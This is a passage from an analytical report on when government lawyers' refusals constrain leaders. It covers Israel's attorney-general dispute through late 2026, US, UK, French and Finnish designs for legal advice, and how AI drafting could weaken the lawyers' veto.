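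The government's supporters argued that no unelected official should be able to both veto ministers' decisions and prosecute the ministers. In JNS's *Knesset passes in first reading bill to split AG role*, the constitutional lawyer Shaul Sharf said that no other country had such an "unelected clerk" and that England's nearest equivalent was a politician. Baharav-Miara's predecessor, Avichai Mandelblit, had indicted Netanyahu in 2020, but she was in charge of the prosecution while telling Netanyahu's ministers what they could do. Critics of the 1993 rule can also point out that judges made it, and that two judges then on the court, Shamgar and Aharon Barak, had built up the office's independence as attorneys general.

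They also had examples of Baharav-Miara being wrong. She had wanted the government to hold a competition for civil service commissioner, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled three to two that it did not have to. According to The Yeshiva World's *Blow to Attorney General*, Sohlberg wrote that the dispute had left the post vacant for a long time only to end where it began. On 1 June the court also upheld Netanyahu's choice of Roman Gofman to lead Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, although she had asked it to reject the appointment.

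These defeats show that her advice could delay an elected government's lawful decision for months, but also that ministers who thought her wrong could win in court. In 2025 Baharav-Miara argued that Levin had picked out exceptions. Her office had supported many hundreds of government decisions and bills, represented the government in thousands of cases, and defended many of its policies in the Gaza war. She wrote that ministers would be above the law if they could remove an adviser for opposing illegal acts.

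She objected that splitting the office would expose both jobs to political pressure over particular cases, and said the Shamgar Commission had rejected the idea for this reason. Israel National News' *Bill to split role of Attorney General passes first reading* reported that the new prosecutor general could reconsider the charges against Netanyahu. The proposed selection committee would have limited that danger, but a prime minister on trial was still a poor sponsor for the change.

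In July the coalition divided the bill and passed only part of it, by 65 votes to 51. From 1 January 2027, the new law lets the government set aside the attorney general's opinion in individual cases and hire outside counsel. The government could also choose the attorney general without the vetting committee and dismiss her over disagreements. According to Baruch's *Law limiting the Attorney General's powers approved* (2026), Simcha Rothman, the Knesset member who led the effort, left splitting the attorney general's office until after the election. The Media Line's *Knesset Passes Law Splitting Attorney General's Role, Expanding Government Powers* reported instead that the law did split the office.

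The law therefore removed the adviser's veto but kept the combination of powers that the law's supporters had complained about. Unless the office is split, a government that appoints its own attorney general also appoints the head of the prosecution. Opponents, including the Israel Bar Association, immediately petitioned the Supreme Court.

### After the election of October 2026

The election on 27 October gave Netanyahu's bloc 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats. Opposition parties led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, won 48, and Arab parties won the other 19. Netanyahu and his party, Likud, said the election had been "stolen" through an illegal influence operation that helped the Arab parties, but they published no evidence of systematic fraud.

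Shin Bet was investigating possible foreign funding of campaigns to influence the vote. Zini wanted to question four Arab politicians as suspects, including party leaders Mansour Abbas and Ahmad Tibi. He also wanted to classify the affair as a national security case, which would have allowed wiretaps and the collection of phone records. According to Mediafax's *Procurorul general al Israelului cere dovezi privind presupusa fraudă electorală*, Baharav-Miara opposed that classification and would not authorise questioning without evidence, although investigators reportedly had more substantial information about one of the four.

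The attorney general later said that she knew of no evidence that came "even close to affecting the election results", according to Ynet's *Attorney general says no evidence foreign interference swayed election*. Sohlberg, who chaired the elections committee, also defended the result. Police reportedly told prosecutors that the evidence did not justify questioning the party leaders.

This refusal resembles the Justice Department's in January 2021 more than any of her others do. A leader who had lost his majority was calling the election stolen, and the head of a security agency wanted to interrogate politicians whose votes would help decide who governed next. Baharav-Miara could insist on evidence because she headed the prosecution service, the part of her job that the government most wanted to take away.

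The prosecution of Netanyahu was going less well for the attorney general. The trial judges had twice recommended dropping the bribery charge, the most serious he faced, and Mandelblit's testimony that autumn raised new questions about how prosecutors had built the case. She refused to meet the judges behind closed doors but said she was open to negotiating a settlement, according to Sharon's *AG declines to speak directly with judges in Netanyahu trial*. On 25 November, after ordering her to appear, the judges again recommended dropping the charge. They also advised prosecutors to reconsider a second case and seek a deal in the third.

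Eisenkot's bloc had not yet formed a government, but with the Arab parties it could count on 67 votes. On 17 November it elected one of its allies as speaker, then introduced a bill to repeal the July law. Levaton reports in *Knesset panel advances repeal of law curbing attorney general's powers* that Rothman called the committee's hurried work "a farce from beginning to end" and that members of the outgoing coalition sat out its vote. The committee's chair, Efrat Rayten, promised that new legislation on the attorney general's office would follow without time pressure.

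The repeal bill passed its first reading by 53 votes to 35 in the session that began on 30 November, and must pass two more readings. Eisenkot has until 6 December to form a government and can ask for another 14 days, according to Fakti's *The Knesset Takes a Step Toward Repealing Netanyahu's Reform*. The July law will take effect on 1 January, when Netanyahu may still be caretaker prime minister, unless the bill passes in time or the court intervenes.

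## When refusals held and when they failed

Gali Baharav-Miara could keep refusing in Israel because ministers had to follow her advice and could not quickly dismiss her. Few lawyers in the other cases had either advantage, but some still changed what their governments did.

| Case | Who refused | Willing replacement | Signature required by law | Public at the time | Outside pressure | What the refusal changed |
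|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dachau killings, 1933 | Hartinger (1) | Yes | No | No | None | Killings paused for some weeks; evidence survived |
| Firing of Cox, 1973 | Richardson, Ruckelshaus (2) | Yes, Bork | Yes, the attorney general's or acting attorney general's | Yes | Courts, Congress, press | Five days' delay, then a much higher price |
| Iraq war, 2003 | Wilmshurst (1) | Not needed | No | Departure only, not the reasons | Weak; the Commons voted for war | Nothing at the time |
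| Surveillance, 2004 | Ashcroft, Comey, Goldsmith and others, with the FBI director | Yes, Gonzales | No | No | Election year, fear of exposure | One part suspended, then resumed under a court order |
| Libya, 2011 | Krass, Johnson (2) | Yes, Bauer and Koh | No | Soon after the decision | Weak; Congress divided | Criticism |
| Travel ban, 2017 | Yates (1) | Yes, Boente | No | Yes | Courts | Almost nothing |
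| Internal Market Bill, 2020 | Jones, Keen (2) | Yes | No | Yes | House of Lords, EU | Helped opponents, who defeated the clauses |
| Letter to Georgia, 2021 | Rosen, Donoghue and most division heads | Yes, Clark | No | No | Count of votes three days away | Letter never sent |
| Adams case, 2025 | Sassoon and at least six others | Yes, under pressure | Some prosecutor's, not hers | Yes | Judge | Case dropped, but for good |
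| Comey and James charges, 2025 | Siebert, with others reluctant | Yes, Halligan | Yes, a lawfully appointed prosecutor's | Yes | Judges | Indictments thrown out |
| Israel, 2023–2026 | Baharav-Miara (1) | Private counsel, with her consent | Her advice was binding | Yes | Supreme Court, protests | Some acts blocked, others delayed |

Leaders had a willing replacement available in nearly every case, including the two in which an American president backed down. Gonzales had already certified the surveillance programme in 2004, and in 2021 Clark was in the Oval Office asking for the job. The cases differed more in how much the leader stood to lose by using the replacement.

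### Joint refusals by a leader's own appointees

In the two American cases where the president backed down, senior appointees of his own party were ready to resign together. In 2004 the Bush White House gave way only when almost the whole leadership of the Justice Department seemed prepared to resign, according to *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel* (Morrison, 2011). Neither Bush nor Trump could dismiss these appointees as partisan enemies.

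Refusals can hold without joint action. In April 2018 Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general, refused to prosecute Hillary Clinton and James Comey. Trump told aides that he would prosecute Clinton himself, and the White House counsel, Don McGahn, tried to stop him by offering to write a memorandum on the law. Nobody had threatened a mass resignation, but no charges followed during Trump's first term. Lederman (2024) discusses the episode, which *The New York Times* had just reported in detail, in *A Vivid Illustration of the Impact of the Roberts Court's Radical New "Unitary Executive" Doctrine*.

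Joint action is not always enough. Seven prosecutors left over the Adams case, including Sassoon and Hagan Scotten, who had both clerked for conservative Supreme Court justices. Six more resigned in Minnesota in January 2026. But the attorney general and her deputies were giving the orders, and they could do without the prosecutors who left. Lubet (2026), in *Principled Resignation*, writes that Trump has repeatedly shown he does not care about resignations. He did care in January 2021, because Clark's letter was worth little without the department's reputation. A threat to resign works only on a leader who needs the people making it. Richardson and Ruckelshaus weakened their threat in 1973 by refusing one after the other and encouraging Bork to stay.

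### When replacements are scarce

Leaders rarely run out of lawyers, partly because they choose them. Vermeule points out in *Constitutional Counselors* that the highest officials have partial and sometimes total discretion over who advises them. The US Justice Department employs more than 10,000 lawyers, according to the law professors Roiphe and Green. It lost two-thirds of the branch that defends Trump's policies, which made the work slower and worse, but it still found people to do it.

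A shortage of willing lawyers has mattered most where the law limited who could sign. Halligan was willing to sign the Comey indictment, but she did not lawfully hold her post, and no other prosecutor had signed it. Nixon nearly faced the same problem, since Bork believed he was last in the line of succession. A leader who controls the legislature can quickly remove this protection. Israel's law of July 2026 would let ministers hire outside lawyers without the attorney general's consent.

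Fear of a worse replacement can also persuade a reluctant lawyer to stay. Lubet gives the example of Edward Loring, a Boston judge who also decided claims under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which helped slaveholders recover people who had escaped. In 1854 many Bostonians urged him to resign instead of hearing the case of Anthony Burns. Loring answered, "Will those who call the statute merciless commit it to a merciless judge?" He gave Burns's lawyer considerable latitude at a four-day hearing, then sent Burns back to slavery in Virginia. Like Schlegelberger in Germany, Loring never reached the point at which he would refuse. Bork has a better claim to this defense, because he refused the order to fire three more of Cox's lawyers.

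### Exposure and someone able to act on it

In 2004 and 2021, exposure helped most while it was still a threat, because Bush and Trump could avoid a scandal by giving way. Once a refusal is public, the leader has already suffered much of the damage and has less reason to retreat. Within two days of the White House publishing its legal argument on Libya, a newspaper reported that Obama had rejected his lawyers' advice, but the military campaign continued for four more months.

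Publicity after a refusal helps if it reaches someone with the power to act. Sassoon's letter gave a judge reasons to scrutinize the Adams motion. Congress also helped the military lawyers who objected to harsh interrogation after 2001. Jack Goldsmith, who had withdrawn the main interrogation opinion, recalls in Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department* that the Bush administration overrode these lawyers but did not fire them. The Republican senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham took up their cause, which led to the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. Goldsmith says the Act ended the harsh interrogations.

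Twenty years later, the military's lawyers had no such help. After Hegseth fired the services' top lawyers, the Senate confirmed their replacements by voice vote without hearings. Congress did require the defence secretary to give it a reason for any such firing, which Goldsmith calls a very weak response. Goldsmith also thinks judges cannot review the boat strikes, so the lawyer at Southern Command who reportedly objected to them had no court to turn to. The lawyer's commander, Admiral Alvin Holsey, stepped down late in 2025, reportedly in part because he disagreed with the strikes, but they continued.

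A legislature can also help the leader. The House of Commons approved the Iraq war the day after seeing a legal summary that left out its author's doubts, and in 2007 Congress gave the NSA more power than Bush had claimed.

### Deadlines

A short deadline helps the person refusing if the leader loses the opportunity once it passes. Trump had 17 days left in office when he considered promoting Clark. The time limit on the Comey charges hurried Halligan and ruled out simply bringing them again.

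Deadlines can also push lawyers towards approval. British troops were already in the Gulf and war was about to start when the armed forces asked Lord Goldsmith whether it would be lawful. Some deadlines have no effect unless somebody enforces them. The War Powers Resolution gave Obama 60 days in Libya, but he let the date pass, and neither Congress nor a court made him stop.

### Stopped, delayed, rewritten or made more expensive

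Refusals have seldom stopped an act outright. The clearest case in which they did is Clark's letter, which nobody sent. More often they cause delay, and its value depends on what others do with the time. Cox used his extra days in October 1973 to explain to the country why he would not obey. Hartinger's few weeks at Dachau saved some lives, but no court or newspaper could take up his evidence.

In other cases the government kept most of what it wanted and found a better legal basis for it, so a refusal can end up making an act more durable. The internet surveillance that Bush suspended in March 2004 came back in July with a judge's order and new limits. The main torture opinion was also replaced, but the refusal achieved less. Ackerman (2011), in *Lost Inside the Beltway*, stresses that the new opinion still treated waterboarding as lawful.

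Objections may also lead to better legal protection for the people carrying out the act. The secret opinion on the boat strikes reportedly contains a long section on defences that officials and troops could use if prosecuted. Goldsmith expects that the Pentagon insisted on it. He says the last OLC opinion he remembers with such a section was the August 2002 opinion on interrogation. If he is right about the Pentagon, the lawyers' worries made the troops safer from prosecution without helping the people on the boats.

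Sometimes the act goes ahead but does the leader more damage. Nixon got Bork's signature and still lost the tapes, because judges and Congress were also pursuing them. The administration got the Adams case dismissed but lost the chance to revive it. The damage doesn't always fall on the leader, though. After Joseph Thompson resigned in Minnesota, Minneapolis's police chief said that losing him was a serious blow to the state's fraud cases.

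### What the record leaves out

These cases are a poor sample, because an official who hears in a meeting that a plan is illegal may drop it and leave no record of the refusal. Deborah Pearlstein, a law professor, tried to find out how often this happens. For *Lawyering the Presidency* (2022), she asked 38 former national security officials, from a pool of 163, how they had made decisions about military force between 2001 and 2017. She left out people whose main job had been to give legal advice. More than half said that government lawyers had at least once surprised them with their advice or told them no, and hardly any of those occasions would appear in a history of resignations.

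The accounts of the refusals we know about are flattering. Comey, Jack Goldsmith and Bork all gave their own accounts of what happened, and Pearlstein calls government lawyers' views of their own role "inescapably self-interested".

It is also hard to know what a leader would have done otherwise. Renan (2017), in *The Law Presidents Make*, observes that it can be impossible to tell whether a president obeyed the law or made a political calculation. In March 2004 Bush may have become convinced that his officials were right about the law, or merely that he could not risk losing them.

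### The dispute over whether lawyers constrain presidents

Mortenson points out in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* that many legal rules work only if the people they bind comply voluntarily. Scholars disagree about whether a president's own lawyers can get him to comply. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the lawyers mostly can't. They call the Office of Legal Counsel the "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", whose job is to justify what the president wants, and say that if it refuses, he may treat it as just another adviser.

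Bruce Ackerman agrees that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is too compliant but thinks this is dangerous. He points partly to staffing. Before Jimmy Carter's presidency, only the head of OLC and one deputy were political appointees, and the rest were long-serving government lawyers. By 2011, appointees generally held all the senior posts, and most of the other lawyers were young and left within two or three years. That leaves two or three senior career lawyers to defend the office's traditions against the White House. The president's lawyers can also call OLC while it is working on a question, without putting their arguments in writing.

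Ackerman and Morrison also interpret the same count differently. Morrison found that about 13 per cent of OLC's published opinions for the White House were more or less clear refusals. Ackerman thinks the figure would fall below 10 per cent if it included secret opinions on national security, where he expects OLC to defer more. Morrison cautions that the count also misses plans that officials abandon after an informal warning, because these never become opinions. Neither can show how much the count leaves out, so it doesn't settle their disagreement.

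Morrison's main argument is that each administration has a reason to respect OLC's refusals, because a favourable opinion helps a president only if people believe the office might have said no. Morrison called Ackerman's account alarmist in a review of Ackerman's earlier book, and Wittes (2011), in *Trevor Morrison on Bruce Ackerman*, thought the review "rather devastating". Ackerman replied that Morrison was generalising from Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, who had both taught constitutional law, and that future presidents might care much less.

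Daphna Renan, a law professor who once worked at OLC, explains why the incentive can fade. She argues that legal review inside the executive has never been an outside check, because presidents design it to serve their own needs. Carter wanted to rebuild public trust after Watergate, so he gave up some control over individual legal questions to gain credibility overall. Later presidents wanted more freedom on each question. Courts and Congress were also forcing the release of OLC's written opinions, and the interrogation opinions had damaged its reputation. Presidents therefore relied more on informal advice from lawyers in several departments. Renan suggests asking whether a legal institution survives when it becomes inconvenient.

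Pearlstein's survey is the best evidence that government lawyers have influence. Of 28 officials who answered the question, 27 had felt they should know or seek government lawyers' views before a military operation. She found that lawyers sometimes stopped a plan, but also made unilateral action easier by telling officials who would have preferred to ask Congress first that they did not need to. The survey was small, its participants chose to take part, and it covered only officials who had served before Trump took office.

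A lawyer has real power if the person who must act will wait for the lawyer's answer. In 2017, senators asked General Robert Kehler, a former commander of America's nuclear forces, about a presidential order to launch that lawyers had not checked. He said he would have answered, "I am not ready to proceed."

Jack Goldsmith's view has changed with events. In his book *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argued that the decade after the 2001 attacks had produced "strong legal and constitutional constraints on the presidency". In early 2026 he wrote in Executive Functions that almost every earlier administration had accepted that the law might forbid what the president wanted, and that Trump's second administration had rejected this "root and branch". Both positions can be true if the constraints depended on presidents choosing to keep them, as Renan's account implies.

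Morrison warned in 2011 that if presidents often overruled OLC, it would probably start tilting its opinions to stay relevant, and outsiders would stop believing it. The opinion rejecting the Presidential Records Act seems to fit that warning, since a judge told White House staff not to rely on it. But by then OLC's leaders had been appointed by a president who had made his legal views binding on everyone in the executive branch, so they may not have needed pressure to say yes.

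## Rules that make government legal advice independent or binding

If legal advice constrains presidents only when they choose to accept it, written rules might be a more reliable check. Such rules can protect the adviser's job, guarantee the adviser a hearing before a decision, make the advice binding, or require its publication. Few countries have all of these protections, and a leader who wants to avoid the advice can usually exploit a missing one.

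### Binding advice in Washington and secret advice in London

Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) bind the executive branch by custom, although the president can dismiss the head of the office at any time. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memo from the office's acting head, tells staff to give their best understanding of the law, not "simply an advocate's defense" of what the administration wants. It also tells them to consult agencies with relevant expertise and have a second deputy review every draft, steps that John Yoo skipped in some of his opinions.

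The weakness of these rules is that only OLC enforces them. The 2010 memo updated a memo dated 16 May 2005, the same month OLC again approved the CIA's harsh interrogation techniques. After the first interrogation opinion became public, nineteen former OLC lawyers published ten principles for the office. Johnsen (2007) wanted Congress to lead the debate about such standards, but they have remained internal.

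The memo also commits OLC to publishing its significant opinions promptly, especially those that declare a statute unconstitutional. For example, OLC posted its opinion on the Presidential Records Act a day after signing it, according to the Justice Department's list. But OLC may withhold classified opinions and confidential advice. The memo's example of confidential advice is an opinion that a plan would be illegal, after which officials drop the plan. Officials might stop asking for advice if OLC published such opinions, which is a fair concern, but withholding them means that the public rarely sees OLC say no.

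Britain's attorney general is a minister whom the prime minister can dismiss. The attorney general's advice overrides that of other government lawyers. Policy Exchange's *Conflicts of Interest and the Law Officers Convention* explains that, by convention, the government does not reveal what the attorney general advised or whether the attorney general gave advice at all. The government has made a few exceptions, including the opinion on the Iraq war and, after votes in the Commons in 2018, advice on Northern Ireland's position under the Brexit agreement.

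Gordon Brown's government considered giving the job of chief legal adviser to an independent career lawyer, then dropped the idea. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The roles of the Lord Chancellor and the Law Officers* (2023) also rejected a non-political post, because a politician understands what colleagues want and has more "clout" with them. The committee thought most advice should stay private because publishing it could damage the government in court, but it saw a strong case for publishing advice on the use of armed force.

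The committee was more worried about the low legal standard that government lawyers applied. They could clear any action for which there was a "respectable" legal argument, which the committee called a "fig leaf" where war was concerned. Successive attorneys general have since rewritten the guidance. Under the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026), issued in September, lawyers must call a plan unlawful only if no "tenable" argument supports it, meaning one that a lawyer could properly put to a court. Otherwise they should tell the minister that going ahead is "proper and constitutional", even if the government would have a more than 70 per cent chance of losing.

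Sir Jonathan Jones, who resigned over the Internal Market Bill, introduced the original guidance in 2015. Jones (2026), in *New government, new legal risk guidance*, doubts that the new version will change how lawyers work, but thinks it encourages ministers to take more risks. He points out that under the new guidance a minister could properly do something that is 90 per cent likely to be unlawful and that no court will ever examine.

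### Compulsory consultation in France and Finland

The French constitution of 1958 requires the government to send its bills to the Conseil d'État, a body of senior lawyers that is also the highest administrative court, before ministers adopt them. In 2003 the Constitutional Council struck down an electoral threshold because the government had changed it after consulting the Conseil d'État. Ministers can usually reject the Conseil d'État's advice, but a few decisions, such as stripping a naturalised citizen of French nationality, need its agreement. Since 2015 the government has published most of the Conseil d'État's opinions on bills.

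Charles de Gaulle showed the limits of advisory opinions in October 1962. He wanted voters to elect the president directly, and put this change to a referendum without first getting parliament's approval, which the constitution's amendment procedure required. The Conseil d'État advised that this was unconstitutional, but de Gaulle held the referendum anyway and won with about 62 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Council then ruled that it had no power to review a law the people had approved.

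Finland's Chancellor of Justice attends the government's formal meetings and checks whether ministers and the president act lawfully. A chancellor who thinks a decision is unlawful must object and give reasons, and must have the objection entered in the minutes if ministers ignore it. When a presidential decision is unlawful, the government must obtain the chancellor's opinion and then tell the president that the decision cannot be carried out. The chancellor can also ask a parliamentary committee to investigate a minister, which may lead to a prosecution. Ministers can still go ahead, but they cannot later claim they were not warned. Most of Tony Blair's ministers, by contrast, voted on the Iraq war without reading their attorney general's doubts about its legality.

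### The American military lawyers

American military lawyers appear to have stronger protection because Congress wrote it into statute. Each service's top lawyer is its Judge Advocate General. Until 2004, the president could end the appointment of the Army's Judge Advocate General "at any time", according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. That October, a few months after the interrogation opinion leaked, Congress deleted those words and set a four-year term. It also barred every "officer or employee of the Department of Defense" from interfering with the Judge Advocate General's independent advice, or with the advice that military lawyers give commanders. The Navy and Air Force have similar rules.

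On 21 February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for nominations to replace the top lawyers of all three services. He removed Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force. Many accounts say he fired three, but the Navy's top lawyer had already resigned, and the admiral filling in stayed on, according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, called the move unprecedented in its author's memory, since these officers are nonpartisan and do not normally leave when an administration does.

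Berger's office had already lost influence. According to a report carried by ABC 17 News, his staff tried to discuss the legal basis for a mass purge they would probably have to defend in court, but an official would speak only to the Army's top civilian lawyer. A week before the firing, a right-wing social media account accused Berger of defying Hegseth's policies on diversity programmes. The Army denied the accusation.

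Democratic senators argued that the firings appeared to break the law against interference, according to *Hirono Leads SASC Colleagues in Demanding Answers on Abrupt Firings*, from Senator Hirono's office. Hegseth's remark about "roadblocks" supports their argument because it comes close to an admission that he objected to the lawyers' advice. But a retired general and former Air Force general counsel, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, said that Hegseth could certainly ask for new nominees.

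The statute's text favours Hegseth on removal. Congress deleted the president's express power to end a Judge Advocate General's appointment but did not forbid him to do so, whereas the next section of the code provides for removing the head of the Army Reserve "for cause". In 1897 the Supreme Court held that a four-year term did not stop a president from removing a US attorney early. The ban on interfering with legal advice applies to Defense Department personnel, who do not include the president. No court seems to have ruled on the firings. Although the law protected the advice, it did not protect the officer giving it from removal, and the next Judge Advocate General will know why the last one was removed.

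Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent lower-ranking military lawyers in tactical units from serving as a check on misuse of the military.

### What Congress tried after Watergate

Senator Sam Ervin, who had led the Senate's Watergate investigation, proposed making the Justice Department independent of the president, with an attorney general serving a six-year term. His bill died after hearings in 1974. Jimmy Carter supported a similar idea in his 1976 campaign, but the following year the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove the attorney general. The department relied instead on internal policies that a later administration can abandon, such as limits on White House contact about particular cases.

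The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 protected prosecutors who investigated presidents and their senior officials. An attorney general who received credible allegations had to conduct a short inquiry and, if it showed grounds to continue, ask three judges to appoint a special prosecutor, later called an independent counsel. Only the attorney general could remove that prosecutor, and only for a serious reason. Firing one on the president's order, as happened to Archibald Cox in 1973, would therefore have been illegal, and a judge could have reviewed it. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–1 in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988).

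The independent counsels were hard to replace or stop. Republicans resented Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Democrats resented Kenneth Starr's pursuit of Bill Clinton. Congress let the law lapse in 1999. Special counsels now work under a Justice Department regulation, as Cox did.

### Proposals still in dispute

POGO wants Congress to require the release of every OLC opinion that is not classified. In a 2018 court brief supporting CREW, another watchdog group, lawyers argued that freedom of information law already generally requires disclosure, because the opinions bind agencies and serve as precedent. An appeals court had let the government withhold one opinion, but the lawyers said that case concerned policy advice for an investigation of past conduct. OLC maintains that a law requiring it to publish its opinions would be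 unconstitutional.

One objection to a publication law is that officials would ask for fewer written opinions. POGO acknowledges this and says research has partly linked the decline in formal opinions to the greater chance of publication. Such a law would therefore work better if officials also had to get a written opinion before taking certain steps, such as disregarding a statute. POGO also favours having one OLC lawyer write a dissent during internal review, an idea it takes from two law professors. A dissenting lawyer might have noticed the cases and clauses missing from Yoo's interrogation opinion and the records act opinion.

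Bruce Ackerman instead proposes a tribunal inside the executive branch, with nine judges nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They would serve staggered twelve-year terms, so no president could quickly replace a majority. They would hear arguments and publish reasoned decisions. A president would find it much harder to shop for a favorable opinion than with OLC, but for the same reason, this proposal conflicts more directly than the others with the president's control of the executive.

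A more modest reform would protect lawyers who decline to sign. Federal law already bars agencies from punishing most civil servants for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. That protection does little for a lawyer who merely finds an argument too weak to sign, and it doesn't cover the political appointees at the top. Congress could write into law the older Justice Department practice of letting lawyers withdraw or leave their names off a brief. The lawyer would keep the job, and the government could still assign someone else.

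### The democratic objection

Each of these protections gives some power to people whom nobody elected. Casey (2023), in *House of Lords Constitution Committee Rejects Significant Reform to UK Law Officers*, makes the case against apolitical chief legal advisers, drawing on Ireland, Israel, Japan and the United States. The argument has three premises:

- Voters choose the government and can remove it, but they cannot remove its lawyers. Casey writes that in the countries he examined, the advisers have what amounts to a veto over policy and are largely unaccountable by design.
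- The law is often uncertain. An adviser who approves only what a court would probably uphold will block plans that have a reasonable legal basis, and the courts never get to consider them.
- Advisers have policy preferences too, and may let them shape obstructive advice without admitting it.

These premises imply that lawyers should advise and leave decisions to elected politicians. Policy Exchange's *From the Rule of Law to the Rule of Lawyers* therefore argues that if a policy has a tenable legal basis, ministers may reject their lawyers' views on whether to proceed with it.

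The premise about voters is true but incomplete, because elected legislators made most of the laws the lawyers apply. A government that dislikes a statute can ask parliament to change it. Voters also cannot judge a minister for overriding legal advice that the minister keeps secret. Some of the rules are less undemocratic than critics suggest. Peretz (2024) points out in *The Policy Exchange Paper on the Attorney General's New Legal Risk Guidelines* that British government lawyers advise ministers rather than instruct them, and that the attorney general who sets the guidelines answers to Parliament.

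Legal uncertainty is a good reason not to require ministers to be nearly certain that their actions are lawful, but a weaker reason to defer to them when no court will hear the case, because the government's own reading of the law is then final. A leader who picks his own lawyers gets people who share his political preferences. Requiring those lawyers to put their reasons in writing at least lets others look for bias.

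Casey's claim about a near-veto doesn't fit the American evidence well. Bush renewed his surveillance programme without the Justice Department's approval in 2004, and Obama rejected OLC's view on Libya. The claim fits Israel better, because ministers there have to win in court to overcome their attorney general's advice. Casey's objection is strongest against advice that binds ministers who can't quickly challenge it before a judge, and much weaker against rules that only require the government to hear, record or publish advice.

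### The president's power to remove

In the United States the objection also has a constitutional form, the unitary executive theory. It holds that because the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, anyone who uses that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. Six Supreme Court justices adopted this reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. They allowed Trump to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, an independent regulator, without the cause its statute required, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials. According to the decision's official summary, if Congress could restrict removals whenever that seemed reasonable, it could take over "most (if not all) of the Department of Justice".

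Three justices dissented, noting that no clause of the Constitution specifically addresses removal and that early Americans disagreed about it. The majority made an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes what the justices left open, including the status of the civil service and of lower-ranking officers, for whom *Morrison v. Olson* had allowed some protection from removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, thought the ruling might give the president power over nearly all federal employees, though other precedents protect them.

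*Slaughter* seems to rule out an attorney general whom the president cannot freely remove, and it would make Ackerman's tribunal very hard to defend. An office that only gave advice might be easier to defend, because the justices did not fully define executive power. But the more binding its advice, the more its members would seem to be using the president's power, and the weaker their claim to job protection would be.

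A president's power to fire a lawyer doesn't make the president's reading of a statute correct. The theory behind that power also depends on voters knowing whom to blame, which is a reason to publish the legal advice a president rejected. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, and that the Senate can still withhold its consent from nominees.

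### Which designs resist replacement

| Design | Adviser's job | Duty to consult | Effect of the advice | Publication | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLC | Removable at will | Mostly custom | Binding unless the president or attorney general overrules it | Presumed, with wide exceptions | Ask another lawyer |
| British attorney general | Removable at will | Government codes | Overrides other government lawyers | Rare | Appoint a more willing one |
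| Conseil d'État | Secure in practice | Constitution | Mostly advisory | Usual for bills since 2015 | Ignore it |
| Finland's Chancellor of Justice | Permanent post | Constitution | Government must record objections it ignores | In the minutes | Proceed and risk an inquiry |
| US military lawyers | Four-year term, no express limit on removal | Ban on interference | Advisory | None required | Replace the lawyer |
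| Israel's attorney general, before the July 2026 law | Dismissal only after a committee's advice | Custom | Binding unless a court disagrees | Often public in court | Change the law |

Only some of these rules make it hard to replace the adviser. Israel's rules did until the governing coalition changed the law, and the American independent counsel law did the same for prosecutors until Congress let it lapse. France and Finland give the adviser a secure position but let ministers override the advice. The remaining designs, along with mandatory publication and protection for lawyers who decline to sign, mostly make it harder for a government to get different advice.

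That consequence depends on other people being willing to impose it. The Senate could have refused to confirm new military lawyers until Hegseth explained the firings, but it confirmed them without hearings.

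## Human signatures, AI drafts and the lawyers' veto

Job protection, binding advice and compulsory consultation all depend on a government needing human lawyers for its legal work. AI drafting, the use of language models to write legal opinions, briefs, orders or rules, makes that need less certain. If one willing lawyer with a good model can do the work of ten, the nine who refuse lose much of their power to slow a leader down. But people also accept a contested act as lawful because someone in the right office has signed it and, unlike a model, can lose something by being wrong.

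### The tasks behind legal cover

To produce legal cover, lawyers research the law and the facts, draft the document, sign it, file it or send it to the people who will rely on it, and answer questions about it. In a small matter one lawyer may do everything. In a large lawsuit dozens of people share the work, and any of them may see enough to object.

| Task | Person US law requires | What AI can take over |
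|---|---|---|
| Research | None | Much of the searching and summarising |
| Drafting | None | Much of the writing |
| Signing | A licensed lawyer for court papers; particular officials for some orders and certifications | Only the physical act |
| Filing | The lawyer whose account sends the paper | The clicking, if the lawyer authorises it |
| Answering questions | In court, a lawyer entitled to appear there | Preparing the answers |

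The person who signs a legal document has never had to write it. Nixon's lawyers drafted the letter Robert Bork used to fire Archibald Cox, and junior lawyers routinely write briefs that their superiors sign. Congress and the courts have imposed duties on people who sign documents and people who hold certain offices, but have left research and drafting almost unregulated.

### Where US law requires a named person

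Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every paper that a represented party files in a federal civil case. A judge must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. A lawyer who presents a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are not frivolous, that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that the purpose is not to harass or delay. The criminal rules also require a lawyer's signature on motions, so the Justice Department had to find a lawyer to sign before it could ask a judge to drop the Adams case.

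Lawyers now file electronically, and a filing counts as signed by a lawyer if they authorise it, it is made through their own account, and their name appears in the signature block. An AI agent could submit the filing, but the account holder would be responsible for its contents.

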